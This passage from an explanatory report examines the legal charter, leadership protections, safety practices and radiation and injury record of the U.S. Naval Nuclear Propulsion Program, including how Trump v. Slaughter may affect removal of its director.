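The order also contains no safety standards. The director sets the limit on workers' radiation doses and the length of the training courses, and can change them without asking Congress. The charter fixes who makes these decisions. This is useful when a careful director has careless superiors, but the same rules would make a careless director hard to remove.

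### How the order became law

A president can normally revoke an executive order, including a predecessor's, with a signature. McKee therefore wanted an act of Congress, and John Lehman, the secretary of the Navy, agreed that there would be one before McKee took over. Congress was at the end of its annual cycle of defense bills, so the plan was to attach the text quietly to an unrelated bill returning captured war art to Germany.

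The plan failed because lobbyists for some defense companies found out and worked hard against it. According to McKee, neither of the two yards that built nuclear ships wanted the rules in law. They had hoped that Naval Reactors would become more like the rest of the Navy once Rickover was gone. Lehman called McKee with the news and offered to ask Reagan for an executive order instead. McKee accepted on condition that he could keep trying for a law. Lehman didn't object, which McKee thought was probably because Lehman didn't expect him to succeed.

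Reagan's executive order gained statutory protection on October 19, 1984. Section 1634 of the Department of Defense Authorization Act for 1985, Public Law 98-525, says in a single sentence that the order "shall remain in force until changed by law". McKee recalled getting this done in the next budget cycle, but it took more than two and a half years, during which Reagan could have withdrawn the order. McKee was speaking in 2000 and had a stake in the story, so he may have gotten other details wrong too. Still, the shipyards' opposition is consistent with their long fight with Rickover over claims. If they did lobby as hard as he said, they must have thought the text would constrain someone.

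The 1984 law leaves the ten sections as an executive order rather than ordinary statute, but no president can revoke or rewrite them alone. In 2003 Congress collected its scattered laws on the Department of Energy's defense work into a single act, stating that it didn't mean to change their substance. The sentence from the 1984 law that protects the order moved into that act too. It is now section 2511 of title 50, and the U.S. Code prints the full order underneath it.

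Section 2406 of the same title is a separate law that people often confuse with this one. It comes from Public Law 106-65, the defense act of October 1999 that created the NNSA, and it took effect in March 2000. Under U.S. Code's *50 USC 2406*, the director now also serves as the NNSA's Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors, and reports to the secretary of energy through the NNSA's head instead of an assistant secretary. The director keeps direct access to the secretary. Otherwise the order stays in force until changed by law, as before. The charter has had the force of law since 1984, and the 1999 act moved the program's civilian half into the NNSA.

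The move to the NNSA brought some extra protection. Under other sections of the U.S. Code, NNSA staff answer to the secretary of energy and to their own chain of command, but to no one else in the Department of Energy. A provision Congress added in 2000 bars the secretary from abolishing or merging any part of the NNSA, or moving its functions elsewhere, with a couple of listed exceptions.

### Safety without an outside regulator

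Unlike a company running a power reactor, the program doesn't need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose inspectors can order commercial reactors to shut down. Section 110 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 exempts reactors that the Department of Defense acquires and uses for military purposes, which covers the ships. It also exempts facilities that contractors build or operate for the government's atomic energy agency, now the Department of Energy, which covers the laboratories and the prototypes on land. When Congress set up the NRC in 1974, it gave the commission power over a short list of the government's own nuclear facilities that didn't include naval prototypes.

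The second regulator that doesn't oversee the naval program is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Congress created it in 1988 to oversee safety at the plants that make nuclear weapons, where the Department of Energy had mostly supervised itself. The board can't give orders, but it can investigate and send public recommendations to the secretary of energy. Its founding law explicitly excludes facilities and activities covered by Executive Order 12344 from its jurisdiction.

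The exemption has limits. The private companies that make naval fuel in Tennessee and Virginia hold NRC licenses. The program also sends its new reactor designs to the NRC for review, although it doesn't need the NRC's approval. But inside the program, the person who sets the radiation standards is also responsible for designing the reactors and getting the ships to sea on time. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it saw a conflict of interest in one agency both promoting and regulating civilian reactors, but it left the naval program as it was.

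The main argument for this arrangement is that the director can't pass the blame. If a separate regulator approves a design that then fails, the designer and the regulator can each blame the other. An outside regulator would also need people who understand naval reactors as well as the program's engineers do, and nearly all such people work for the program or used to.

When McKee took over, he refused an advisory group that would have been a sort of outside check, since he would have reported to it. He later explained that he didn't want the job without the "independence and authority" to do it the way he knew it had to be done.

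Making the director report to a committee would have blurred the line of responsibility that the order had just drawn, and the committee's chairman would have had his own history in the program. But without a committee, the secretary of energy, James Edwards, an oral surgeon by profession, still had to oversee work he wasn't trained to judge. A secretary who can remove the director but can't judge the director's work has to rely on reputation or wait for an accident. Nothing in the charter, however, forbids a secretary from hiring advisers who have no authority over the director.

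### What the law leaves open

The charter lets the two secretaries remove a director without cause, as long as both agree. Many laws that protect officials allow removal only for a cause such as neglect of duty, which the official can dispute in court. Under the charter, a director removed for refusing to relax a standard would probably have no legal complaint.

The charter doesn't guarantee any money either. In McKee's time, a single commercial plant in Tennessee made all the program's fuel, and Rickover had secured funding for a second, government-owned plant as a backup. The program built and tested it, and it qualified to make fuel just before McKee left. After the Cold War ended and budgets fell, the government mothballed the plant. The director couldn't keep it open, despite having full legal responsibility for the fuel supply.

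A hostile president could do the most damage, by telling both secretaries to end the director's term and replacing any secretary who refuses. The president also has to approve the successor, and could look for someone who has the right background but is lax about safety. The law stops a president from revoking the executive order, splitting the job in two or giving the safety standards to another office. It is less clear what happens if the president tells the director to loosen a standard. The charter makes the director responsible for standards but also puts the director under two secretaries, and it has no rule for a direct conflict between the director and the secretaries. If the director refused, the administration would have to decide whether to remove an admiral over reactor safety.

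A president can also get a director to leave early by offering him a better job. In 2015 Barack Obama nominated Admiral John Richardson, who was less than three years into his term as director, to be Chief of Naval Operations. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Obama Torpedoes the Nuclear Navy* (2015) predicted that Richardson would do well but called the nomination a mistake, with possibly grave consequences for the nuclear fleet. Obama may have meant no harm to the program, but a president who wanted a director out could do the same, and few admirals would turn down the top job in the Navy.

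The law is less clear when an admiral is reassigned against his will. The president commands the armed forces and can ordinarily reassign officers. But the charter allows a retired officer or a civilian to be director, so losing a naval assignment, or even leaving the Navy, shouldn't by itself end the appointment. In practice, an admiral would almost certainly obey the order and leave the post.

One hostile secretary acting alone could do much less. Neither secretary alone can dismiss the director or take away the responsibilities that the charter assigns. The charter doesn't mention Naval Sea Systems Command, so a Navy secretary could move the director's office out of it, but the director would still report to the Chief of Naval Operations. The limits on reorganizing the NNSA would restrict a secretary of energy. Either secretary could still make the director's job harder by asking for less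 money, delaying approvals or refusing to appoint a successor. A new Navy secretary can take office between elections, which would change who holds one of the two votes.

The director can also draw money from two departments. McKee paid for most of the early design of the Seawolf propulsion plant with Department of Energy money, because approvals there were less cumbersome than at the Pentagon, and he ordered equipment early in the submarine's development. This upset some people in the Navy secretary's office and the Department of Defense, but McKee had both secretaries' agreement and the work continued. The case suggests that a director with such agreement can keep some work moving when one department is slow.

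Congress can change any of this by passing an ordinary law, with the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. It could repeal the 1984 sentence in a few lines of a defense bill hundreds of pages long. McKee had tried to put the charter into law through a quiet amendment to a bill about paintings, and an opponent could try to remove it the same way. Congress could also keep the charter but cut off the program's funding, or the Senate could refuse to confirm an admiral's fourth star. So far, Congress's main change came in 1999, when it put the director under a different official in the Department of Energy.

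### Removal after *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, because her service didn't fit his administration's priorities. By law, a president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down that limit in *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three and overruled a 1935 precedent. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, and that officials who use it must be removable at will.

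Whether this applies to the director depends on whether the director is a principal or an inferior officer. Bednar (2026) explains in *Slaughter's Silence* that both have significant authority, but a principal officer has no supervisor except the president, while an inferior officer works under a principal officer. Slaughter was a principal officer. The director looks like an inferior one, since two secretaries appoint the director and supervise the work. If the director were a principal officer, the appointment would hardly be valid, because the president has to nominate principal officers and the Senate has to confirm them.

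Congress has had more freedom to protect inferior officers from removal since *United States v. Perkins*, an 1886 case about the Navy. The Navy wanted to save money by discharging a cadet engineer, although the law required a failed examination or a court-martial first. The Court ruled that when Congress lets department heads appoint an inferior officer, it can also restrict how they remove that officer. This rule fits the director's position quite well.

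Lawyers disagree about how much of this survives. Bednar thinks the 2026 decision is best read as applying only to principal officers, but points out that Chief Justice Roberts wrote more broadly. The opinion ends with the rule that "Subordinates who exercise the President's power are subject to removal by him". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the decision left open whether a president can directly fire an inferior officer appointed by a department head. A director would face this question.

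The first court to consider whether *Perkins* still stands, a federal district court in Virginia, held that it does. It ruled for Mary Comans, who supervised about 450 employees as chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency until the administration fired her in February 2025. Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth (2026) describe the ruling in *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* and agree with it, arguing that the president keeps control of inferior officers through the superiors who can overrule them. The administration argued that *Perkins* protects only inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority, a description that comes from a 2020 Supreme Court opinion. If that view prevails, the director would probably lose the protection of *Perkins*, because an official who sets binding safety standards and supervises two national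 laboratories has considerable administrative authority.

A higher court may soon settle more of this. Law360's *Full Fed. Circ. To Hear Immigration Judges' Firing Challenge* reports that the full Federal Circuit appeals court agreed to consider the firing of two immigration judges. The board that hears federal employees' complaints had ruled that the president could remove them at will as inferior officers.

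A broad ruling would matter less for the director than for many officials, since a president can already remove the director through the two secretaries. It would spare the president from having to persuade them, which can be difficult. When Richard Nixon wanted to fire the Watergate special prosecutor in 1973, the attorney general and the deputy attorney general both refused, and the public uproar badly damaged Nixon. A secretary who refused to remove a director over reactor safety could cause a similar uproar, but only if the president still needed the secretary's signature.

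Putting the program under an independent commission would no longer be an obvious way to strengthen it. Law360's *Justices Won't Test NLRB Firing Protections After Slaughter* reports that in October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a fired labor board member's case, leaving in place a ruling that allowed the firing. The NRC's commissioners have the same statutory protection that Slaughter had, and it probably does little to protect them now. A president could most likely fire one of them by letter, whereas removing the director still requires two secretaries to agree, at least until a court rules that the president can do it alone.

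## How does the organization keep reactors safe from day to day?

The charter makes the director responsible for reactor safety but leaves the methods open. Rickover listed his own in a September 1979 article for the government magazine *Management*, which Yang's *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors* reprints in full. He wrote it reluctantly because he thought nobody could learn management by reading about it. He wanted managers to treat a job as their own and expect to keep it indefinitely, accept full responsibility, and master the details. He also wanted them to set priorities, find out directly what is going on, work hard, have someone independent check their work, and put decisions in writing. Finally, he wanted them to face facts, even if that meant ending a project they loved.

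Few people would disagree with this list. Duncan, who wrote his history for the Department of Energy, found the article uninspiring because it covered what managers should do but not how to do it.

The fullest public account of how the Navy keeps its reactors safe from day to day is NASA (2003), which compared the Navy's methods with those of NASA's space shuttle program. The study began in August 2002, and the volume on Naval Reactors came out in July 2003, less than six months after NASA lost the shuttle Columbia. The team's five listed meetings with Naval Reactors total about 25 hours, and a Naval Reactors official signed the report to confirm its accuracy. The report is good evidence of the rules in 2003 but weaker evidence of how well people followed them. Newer public accounts are thinner. The program published no yearly overview from 2021 to 2024, then resumed with Naval Reactors'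 *2025 NNPP Annual Report (Gray Book)* (2025).

### A flat headquarters

In 2003 about 380 people worked at headquarters, some 300 of them engineers, and another 240 worked in field offices at the laboratories, shipyards and contractors' plants. About 40 people reported directly to the director, including 25 section heads and the heads of field offices and the main contractors. Rickover had ridiculed the rule, held by management theorists of his day, that nobody could supervise more than five or six people whose work overlapped. Below the section heads there were usually only two more levels, the group heads and the engineers responsible for particular equipment.

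The sections' responsibilities overlap by design. Some sections are responsible for a type of equipment, such as valves or electrical systems, and others for a subject that affects all equipment, such as materials or radiation. Project officers are responsible for whole classes of ship. If a pump fails, the pump specialists want to know why and which other ships have the same part. The project officer worries about the ship's schedule, and the materials section may suspect the metal. The director hears from all of them, so no section can easily present its view as the only one.

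Every manager at headquarters had technical training, even the head of public communications, which surprised visitors from NASA. Naval officers wore civilian clothes, as the civilian staff did, so an ensign who understood metals could argue with a captain who didn't, without the captain's visible rank deciding the argument.

### Letters, calls and pink copies

Naval Reactors has people write to the director without going through their superiors. In an ordinary hierarchy, bad news tends to get milder as each manager summarizes it for the next one up. According to NASA, the heads of field offices and the main contractors wrote to the director every two weeks in 2003 and also spoke to him privately at least that often. Many of the contractors' next-level managers wrote every four weeks. Captains of nuclear-powered ships wrote every three months when their ships were operating and every month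 during maintenance. Contractors and field staff also had to discuss each letter's subject with the headquarters engineers concerned, so someone could start work on the problem before the director asked about it.

Rickover's version was even more demanding. Around 1980, by Duncan's count, 16 people telephoned him every Monday and Friday, 20 on Wednesdays, and another 19 on Tuesdays and Thursdays. A field representative had to call even with nothing to report. The representative's assistants wrote their own reports, and the representative couldn't read them until they were signed or change them afterward. Rickover distrusted reports that contained no problems, because the writer might not have been looking for any.

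The captain, the shipyard, the laboratory and the field office can all report the same fault to the director, so anyone tempted to leave it out has to assume that somebody else will mention it.

The representative at a shipyard had perhaps the hardest job in this system. Rickover said it took "God-like qualities". The yard's managers were nearby every day with a reasonable explanation for each delay, and a representative who accepted too many of these explanations became useless. Rickover forbade his representatives and their families to socialize with contractors. He also expected representatives to tell a yard what was wrong but never how to fix it, because the yard could blame them if their fix failed.

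The director also receives a copy of every letter a headquarters engineer drafts, before it goes out. Staff call these copies "pinks" because they were traditionally on pink paper. No section head could intercept or change one. In 2003 the director could still put any letter on hold after reading its pink, and the author then had to come and explain it.

This system works only if the director reads the letters. Rickover had his mail brought to him in hospital, sometimes within hours of an operation. If a director only skimmed the letters, the system would look the same from outside. Some public evidence suggests that directors still seek direct contact with crews. For example, *Naval Reactor Visits USS Ronald Reagan* (Gonzalez, 2026) includes a photograph of Houston talking to the carrier's reactor sailors in March 2026.

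### Concurrence and dissent

Naval Reactors makes technical decisions by concurrence, which means a decision needs the recorded agreement of every technical section it affects. In 2003 nobody could take an official action by email, and a telephone conversation counted only if someone wrote it down. When a request arrived, the engineer responsible for that equipment drafted the reply and circulated it to the other sections. The draft had to be the engineer's best effort rather than something for the other sections to repair.

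Each reviewer had to say whether the action was satisfactory in their own field and whether it was a good idea overall. The second question kept a metals expert from approving a bad plan merely because the metal was fine.

If a reviewer objected, the two engineers tried to settle it between themselves, then with their section heads. If they still disagreed, the objector wrote a dissent, and the director heard both sides. The director could then decide or ask for more evaluation. An engineer could not veto a decision, but could force the director to consider an objection. In the shuttle program, by contrast, the program manager decided after hearing from the engineering and safety chiefs. To appeal, the chiefs had to be willing to go over the manager's head.

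The rules also require managers to look for objections when nobody raises any, and to make sure that someone has examined the question critically. Admiral Frank Bowman, the director in 2003, said he felt uncomfortable when an important decision reached him without any differing opinions.

The program teaches this using the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed. Engineers had warned the night before the launch that cold weather might harm the seals, but managers went ahead. Since 1996 Knolls laboratory has run a three-hour seminar on the accident, drawing partly on a book by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who argued that NASA had gradually come to accept damaged seals as normal. A materials engineer explains how the seal failed and what people decided at each point, and then the audience discusses it. By May 2003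 the laboratory had given the seminar 143 times to over 5,000 of the program's staff. Fifteen senior NASA managers attended that month's session, and Bowman told them that nobody had changed it because of the loss of Columbia. NASA had no regular training of this kind for its own managers.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much real dissent these rules produce. Officials have said that minority opinions usually concern very minor differences by the time they reach the director. That may be because engineers settle larger disagreements earlier, or because they seldom raise them.

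### A shipyard asks for an exception

Suppose a shipyard is overhauling a submarine and finds that a new valve for the reactor's cooling loop is slightly thinner at one point than its specification allows. Replacing it would delay the ship by months, and the yard's engineers believe the valve is strong enough. The steps in this invented case follow the rules that NASA described.

Headquarters, not the yard or the Naval Reactors representative there, decides whether to approve the valve. It has technical authority, the power to set technical requirements and to approve or refuse departures from them.

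Naval Reactors tries to set requirements that people can meet, and it usually refuses when a shipyard asks for a waiver. If a limit turns out to be stricter than necessary, headquarters prefers to change it for everyone. NASA, by contrast, set ambitious requirements for the shuttle knowing that some designs would miss them, and had managers sign a waiver each time one did.

The yard sends its request to the laboratory that designed the plant, much as it would to change a test procedure. The laboratory can reject the request. If it wants to support the request, its engineers write a recommendation without first asking headquarters what answer it wants. Experts in related fields review the recommendation, and one of them, a metallurgist, thinks vibration could crack the thin spot. The recommendation must include this objection and the reasons for rejecting it. Because the objection involves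 reactor safety, the writers must also discuss it with the laboratory's general manager. Copies of the recommendation go to the other laboratory and to headquarters.

An engineer in the valve section at headquarters now takes over. After collecting comments and questioning the laboratory, the engineer decides to approve the valve on condition that the crew inspects it every year. The engineer sends the draft reply for concurrence to the sections for materials, fluid systems and reactor safety, and to the submarine's project officer. Because the new inspection would change the crew's work, the section that includes experienced operators on shore duty must also concur. Other sections get a copy for information. Anyone who receives a copy can ask to be added to the concurrence list or suggest someone else, so the engineer can't avoid a difficult colleague by leaving that person off.

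The materials engineer agrees with the metallurgist and refuses to concur. Their section heads can't settle it, so the materials engineer writes a dissent and the director hears the case. The director asks the laboratory to vibrate a similar valve until it fails. If it fails too soon, the yard has to wait for a new valve. If it holds up, the director may still want an inspection every six months instead of every year. That would be a substantial change, so the author would have to go back to everyone who agreed to the earlier version. Even after the letter goes out, the shipyard and the laboratory must speak up if they see a technical mistake in it.

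By then the file contains the request, the recommendation, the objections, the test results, the concurrences and the decision. The shipyard separately records who installed the valve, who inspected the work and what qualifications they had. If a crew finds a crack ten years later, engineers can look up why their predecessors accepted the valve.

Many people could have stopped this request. The laboratory or the valve engineer could have rejected it, and any section on the concurrence list could have held it up until the director ruled. The director could have put it on hold after reading the pink copy, even if everyone else agreed. If the yard had started installing the valve without permission, the field representative could have stopped unsafe work immediately. Only the director could approve the valve over an objection, and nobody on the concurrence list worked for the admiral waiting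 for the submarine.

The obvious drawback is delay. Each morning, Rickover received a list of unanswered letters and the people responsible for them, and a section head with a large backlog could expect to be called in. In an emergency, headquarters may order a cautious temporary measure and study the problem afterwards. In 2003, for example, engineers spent about 36 hours on a question about one circuit, restricted how ships could operate their plants, and then worked overtime on a permanent fix so they could lift the restriction.

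### Choosing and training people

The engineers who review these letters mostly come to headquarters straight from college, as naval officers. In 2003 three senior staff members interviewed each candidate, and so did the director. Those who got in committed to five years. They took a basic course on reactors and then spent six months at a school run by Bettis laboratory, so that everyone had the same grounding in nuclear engineering. Around 1980 that school had over 560 hours of classes, with two hours of study for each hour of lectures. After five years, the program offered to keep the best engineers, either as naval officers or as civilians. The training course still lasts five years, so this part of the system has probably changed little.

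Rickover almost never hired experienced people from elsewhere. Duncan mentions only three exceptions: a physicist who had worked for one of the program's contractors, a lawyer and a former State Department official. When Rickover left, the hundred most senior people had been in the program for an average of 15 years. They knew why earlier engineers had made particular choices, but few had seen how anyone else did the work.

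Officers who will operate reactors at sea go through a separate selection. In 2003, at least two senior engineers interviewed each candidate before the director made the final decision. Beach thought Rickover's interviews were only about dominance, while Duncan thought he was looking for direct answers. When asked about poor grades, young men sometimes replied "No excuse, sir", as the Navy had taught them. The answer infuriated Rickover because it explained nothing. He would have preferred them to admit they were lazy. Operators need that kind of honesty when they have just made a mistake, but neither Duncan nor Beach offers a real test of whether the interviews found it.

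Operators have to keep passing examinations after they qualify. In 2003 they had to requalify every two years with a written examination and sometimes an oral one, and on most ships they also took written examinations at least monthly. The captain, the second-in-command and the engineer officer were exempt from requalifying, but they ran the training and taught many of the sessions.

Under Rickover, an officer who wanted to become a ship's engineer had to return to Washington for more examinations and another interview. Submarine captains had to have qualified as engineers, and they studied at headquarters for three months before taking command. Carrier captains were an exception because they had to be aviators, but they too went through nuclear power school and trained on a prototype reactor. A submarine captain would therefore understand the danger of pushing the reactor past its safe limits.

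The Navy has clearly loosened one of Rickover's training rules. He insisted that naval operators train on working reactors and called simulators unacceptable for them. In September 2026 the Navy's top officer toured training simulators at Charleston, according to the U.S. Navy's *CNO, MCPON Visit Nuclear Power Training Unit Charleston* (2026). The simulators supplement the old training, since students still have to qualify on a working plant. They let students practice emergencies that no one would deliberately cause in a real reactor.

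### Procedures and plants that allow for mistakes

Operators follow written procedures word for word. If conditions don't match the procedure, they stop, and engineers revise the procedure. Rickover applied the same discipline at Shippingport, a civilian power station in Pennsylvania that the program designed and the Duquesne Light Company operated. When operators started up a new core there in August 1977, they raised part of the fuel for seven seconds, waited 23 seconds, and repeated this for hours. A named person had to sign for each step before the next one could begin. The chain reaction became self-sustaining when the fuel was about half an inch higher than the engineers had calculated.

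One of Rickover's representatives watched the Shippingport control room at all times. The representative on duty could not leave during his shift except in certain emergencies, and he could not joke, use first names or do other work. In 25 years the representatives had to intervene to shut down the plant only twice, both times in 1958. Rickover believed they deserved much of the credit for the station's record. Some of his engineers thought the good design mattered more, but he answered that one incompetent person could wreck even a well-designed plant.

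The program's designs give operators time to correct mistakes. Naval reactors are largely self-regulating. Water helps sustain the chain reaction by slowing neutrons down, but when it gets hotter, it expands and slows fewer of them, so the reaction weakens. Spare pumps and valves can take over from broken ones, and large safety margins keep the fuel well short of damage. Engineers must also show, through several separate analyses by different groups, that the reactor and the public would be safe in an accident.

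Naval Reactors allows only alarms that require the operator to do something, so its control panels have relatively few. Crews don't routinely run a plant while ignoring an active alarm. At the Three Mile Island power station, by contrast, operators already had more than 50 active alarms when the 1979 accident began, and another 100 soon went off.

Rickover generally preferred a simple plant under direct human control to an automatic one. The first land prototype had so many automatic shutdown devices that it could hardly run, so he had some of them disabled. Adding such devices can also make a warship less safe, because a submarine that loses power may be in danger even if its reactor is fine.

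NASA judged that a fault in a naval reactor was very unlikely to cause major damage quickly, whereas a fault in the shuttle, or in the rest of a submarine, could do so much sooner. Some of the program's success may therefore come from operators having more time to respond, in which case its record overstates how well the organization works.

In 2003, Bechtel ran the Bettis laboratory and Lockheed Martin ran Knolls. One laboratory led the design of each new reactor and the other reviewed its work, so the reviewers worked for a different company than the designers. Today Fluor runs both laboratories, so the two groups of engineers have the same employer, though they can still disagree.

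### Inspections and small faults

Field staff watch shipyard work on all three daily shifts, usually without warning. At the two laboratories, field offices carried out 919 formal audits over three years around 1990, about six a week. Every two years, around 20 senior people from headquarters inspected each shipyard that did nuclear work, and the director personally presented the findings.

The engineers who write the requirements also go on these inspections. They are harder to fool than a professional auditor with a checklist, and they find out when one of their own rules doesn't work in practice. Before they arrive, the shipyard has to assess itself, and the field office has to assess the yard separately. If headquarters finds a problem that the yard missed, it criticizes the yard for both the problem and the failure to find it, so a manager who hides a weakness risks two bad findings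 instead of one.

Ships' crews face a yearly inspection called the Operational Reactor Safeguards Examination. In 2003 a board of four to seven people, including one or two former captains, spent two or three days aboard each ship. It gave the whole engineering department a written examination, checked its records, interviewed sailors and watched the crew handle mock emergencies. The board reported to the ship's superiors and to Naval Reactors at the same time, so neither could hide a poor result from the other. These checks depend on honesty, but some sailors have cheated on examinations and some workers have falsified records.

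Starting a new ship's reactor for the first time requires even more agreement. A group from the shipyard, the crew, the field office and the laboratory must approve each test unanimously, and any member can stop a test that looks unsafe. Headquarters examines the crew, and the director personally gives permission to start the reactor.

The program tries to prevent large accidents by correcting small faults. It pictures problems as a triangle, with many minor deficiencies at the bottom, fewer near misses in the middle and a few serious incidents at the top. When something goes wrong, the people involved meet quickly to establish what happened, without assigning blame. For a more serious event, managers hold a second meeting about the underlying causes and how to check that the remedy works. Captains must report incidents directly to the director, and other ships receive the reports so they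 can look for the same problem. In one class for future captains, an instructor discusses megacuries of radioactivity, and another then discusses picocuries, which are a billion billion times smaller. The second talk is meant to persuade captains that they will never have to deal with megacuries if they take care of problems at the picocurie level.

The threshold for reporting is low. When the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, read more than 1,700 reports from the land-based reactors in 1991, it found problems such as blown fuses, loose wires and trainees' mistakes. A new captain can learn from these without waiting for a disaster.

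This approach has two weaknesses. Many small faults have nothing to do with how a core might melt, so fixing them doesn't necessarily make a rare, severe accident less likely. And a captain who has to report an incident to the director may be tempted to call it a near miss. Inspectors partly address this by reading the ship's own records of minor events to check whether the captain has classified events honestly.

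### Paying contractors without bonuses

In 2003 the companies that ran the laboratories and bought major components had cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts. The government paid their costs plus a fee agreed in advance. They got no bonus for finishing early or under budget, so they couldn't make more money by hurrying a test. To get their contracts renewed, they had to satisfy Naval Reactors.

These contracts give a company little reason to save money, so the customer has to know enough to judge whether the work is worth its cost. Naval Reactors has hundreds of engineers who can do this. An agency that knew less than its contractors would probably pay for a lot of unnecessary work.

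The rest of the supply chain had ordinary commercial incentives. Component makers usually worked for a fixed price, so they could increase their profit by spending less. Naval Reactors therefore hand-picked government inspectors to watch the critical processes at 30 to 35 important suppliers. Shipbuilding contracts included rewards and penalties for cost and schedule, so the shipyards had financial reasons to hurry. Naval Reactors relied on its field offices to catch any harm this did.

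### Safety without a separate safety department

Naval Reactors has a reactor safety section, but in 2003 it was only one of the 25 sections and had no special veto. It analyzed possible accidents, followed what civilian regulators were learning, and reviewed other sections' decisions. Its head had no equipment to deliver, and so felt less pressure to trade safety for lower cost. But the engineer who wrote a letter about a valve remained responsible for the valve's safety, whatever the safety section thought.

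In *Technical Culture & Safety*, a set of slides from Naval Reactors, Mosquera (2004) argues that concern for safety has to be everywhere and can't mainly be the job of an oversight group. One reason is that a designer who expects a safety office to catch mistakes may look less carefully for them. A separate office may also learn of a problem only after the designers have made the important choices, when changes cost far more. It also shares a difficulty with outside regulators that NASA described as a dilemma: the more independent reviewers are, the less current their knowledge tends to be.

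But when safety is part of everyone's job, the director's conflict between safety and schedule extends to the rest of the staff. Rickover warned in his 1979 article that when people share responsibility, nobody is really responsible. The program therefore names one engineer as the author of each decision. That helps when something goes wrong with a particular valve, but less when several decisions that each looked reasonable combine to cause a problem. Sharing responsibility may also make reviewers careless, just as it may designers. Someone who sees ten other signatures on a letter can easily assume that one of those people has checked it properly.

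Concurrence also can't catch a mistake that all the reviewers share. Most of them joined as young graduates, attended the same school and spent their careers in the same program. If they all learned the same wrong assumption, asking more of them to sign won't help. They get some outside knowledge by studying other organizations' accidents and by sending new designs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for review. But the commission looks mainly at designs, and other outside safety reviews happen only occasionally.

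The greatest weakness is that no one inside the organization can overrule the director. The section heads, field offices and laboratories can only give warnings. This works well when the director is careful and has time to think. If the director is in a hurry, an engineer can still refuse to concur and write a dissent, but the director decides what to do about it.

The NASA team called the program world-class, but it recommended that NASA make its own safety offices stronger and more independent rather than get rid of them.

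## How good is the safety record, and what has gone wrong?

Officials say that the program has never had a reactor accident, and that no release of radioactivity from its reactors has harmed people or the environment. The program reported that by December 2024 it had accumulated over 7,600 reactor-years and was operating 97 reactors. It had reported 5,400 reactor-years in 2003, and Department of Energy (2021) gave the total as over 7,100. These totals are consistent with a fleet of about 100 reactors, which adds about 100 reactor-years every year.

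Officials also cite the distance the ships have traveled, which had passed 179 million miles by April 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026). Distance is a poor measure of risk because a reactor can also have an accident at a pier or in a shipyard.

How good the safety record looks depends on what counts as a reactor accident. Engineers usually use the term only for an event that damages the fuel or lets fission products escape from it. A submarine can sink, leak coolant or injure its crew without having a reactor accident in this sense.

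The program also claims that no accident in its history has exposed anyone to 10 rem or more of external radiation (Mueller et al.). That dose is twice the yearly limit, and the Department of Energy must appoint an investigation board after any accident that causes it.

But an injury can fall outside it. In 1955 a tiny radioactive particle lodged in the ear canal of a worker at one of the program's Energy Department sites and stayed there for about nine days. The worker lost 65 percent of the hearing in that ear and won compensation in 1959. Mueller, Caskey and Tyson (2026) describe this case in *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* and repeat two pages later that no incident at these sites ever called for a board. Both can be true because the particle gave a very high dose to the eardrum and probably little to the rest of the body.

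The program also keeps its own count of "radiological incidents," but over the years it has widened the definition to include smaller and smaller mistakes. This keeps people looking for faults, but Mueller and colleagues concede that it also means the count can't show whether performance has improved.

### The latest figures

The program published its figures for 2025 in May 2026. Most of them were slightly worse than the year before, though still low.

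| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total dose, ships and bases (rem) | 89 | 104 |
| Total dose, shipyards (rem) | 176 | 236 |
| Average dose per person, ships and bases (rem) | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Average dose per person, shipyards (rem) | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| Average dose per person, Energy Department sites (rem) | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Serious near misses | 39 | 51 |

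The total dose, which is the sum of everyone's individual doses, rose in the shipyards mainly because more ships were in overhaul. It rose at the Energy Department sites as workers took an old prototype reactor out of service. The Navy's 2025 total was about 2 percent of that in 1966, the worst year, although the Navy has more nuclear ships now than it did then.

The program estimates that if 10,000 workers each received an extra 1 rem over a career, about four more of them might die of cancer, on top of the 2,000 who would die of it anyway. Doses in 2025 totaled about 365 rem, including 25.4 rem at the Energy Department sites. By that estimate, they would eventually cause about 0.15 deaths, or one death for every seven years of exposure at that level. The doses from 1966 alone would cause about seven deaths. These estimates assume that risk is proportional to dose even when doses are tiny,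 which scientists dispute, and the true risk could be zero.

Studies of the workers are mostly reassuring. Researchers at Johns Hopkins followed 372,047 shipyard workers from 1957 to 2011 and found that radiation workers died of cancer slightly less often than their colleagues or the general public. A study of 85,498 enlisted submariners found 584 cancer deaths, compared with an expected 685. These rates are low partly because people have to be healthy to get these jobs. But a study of one yard found that leukemia risk rose slightly with radiation dose, and a 2024 update of the Johns Hopkins work found more cancers of the airways, which smoking and asbestos may explain. Asbestos has clearly killed shipyard workers, whether or not they worked with radiation.

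The program's injury rate is almost the same as that of the rest of the Department of Energy, which was 0.72 in 2025. Mueller and colleagues stress that the program's rate is less than a third of the rate in general industry, which was 2.6 in 2024. The rest of the department is a fairer comparison, because general industry includes factories and warehouses, while the program's figure covers only its laboratories, its other Energy Department sites and the training ships at Charleston, not the shipyards or the fleet.

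Injuries that keep someone off work are more common in the program than in the department. The program's rate rose from 0.20 cases per 200,000 hours in 2021 to 0.29 in 2025, while the department's fell from 0.19 to 0.16. Mueller and colleagues attribute some of the recent increase to security guards hurting themselves in fitness tests. The program also had 51 near misses in 2025, the most in five years. These are events, such as electric shocks and falls of more than six feet, that could have caused serious injury but did not. Many involved subcontractors who worked at height without proper protection. No one has died at work at these sites since 1986.

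### What zero accidents can prove

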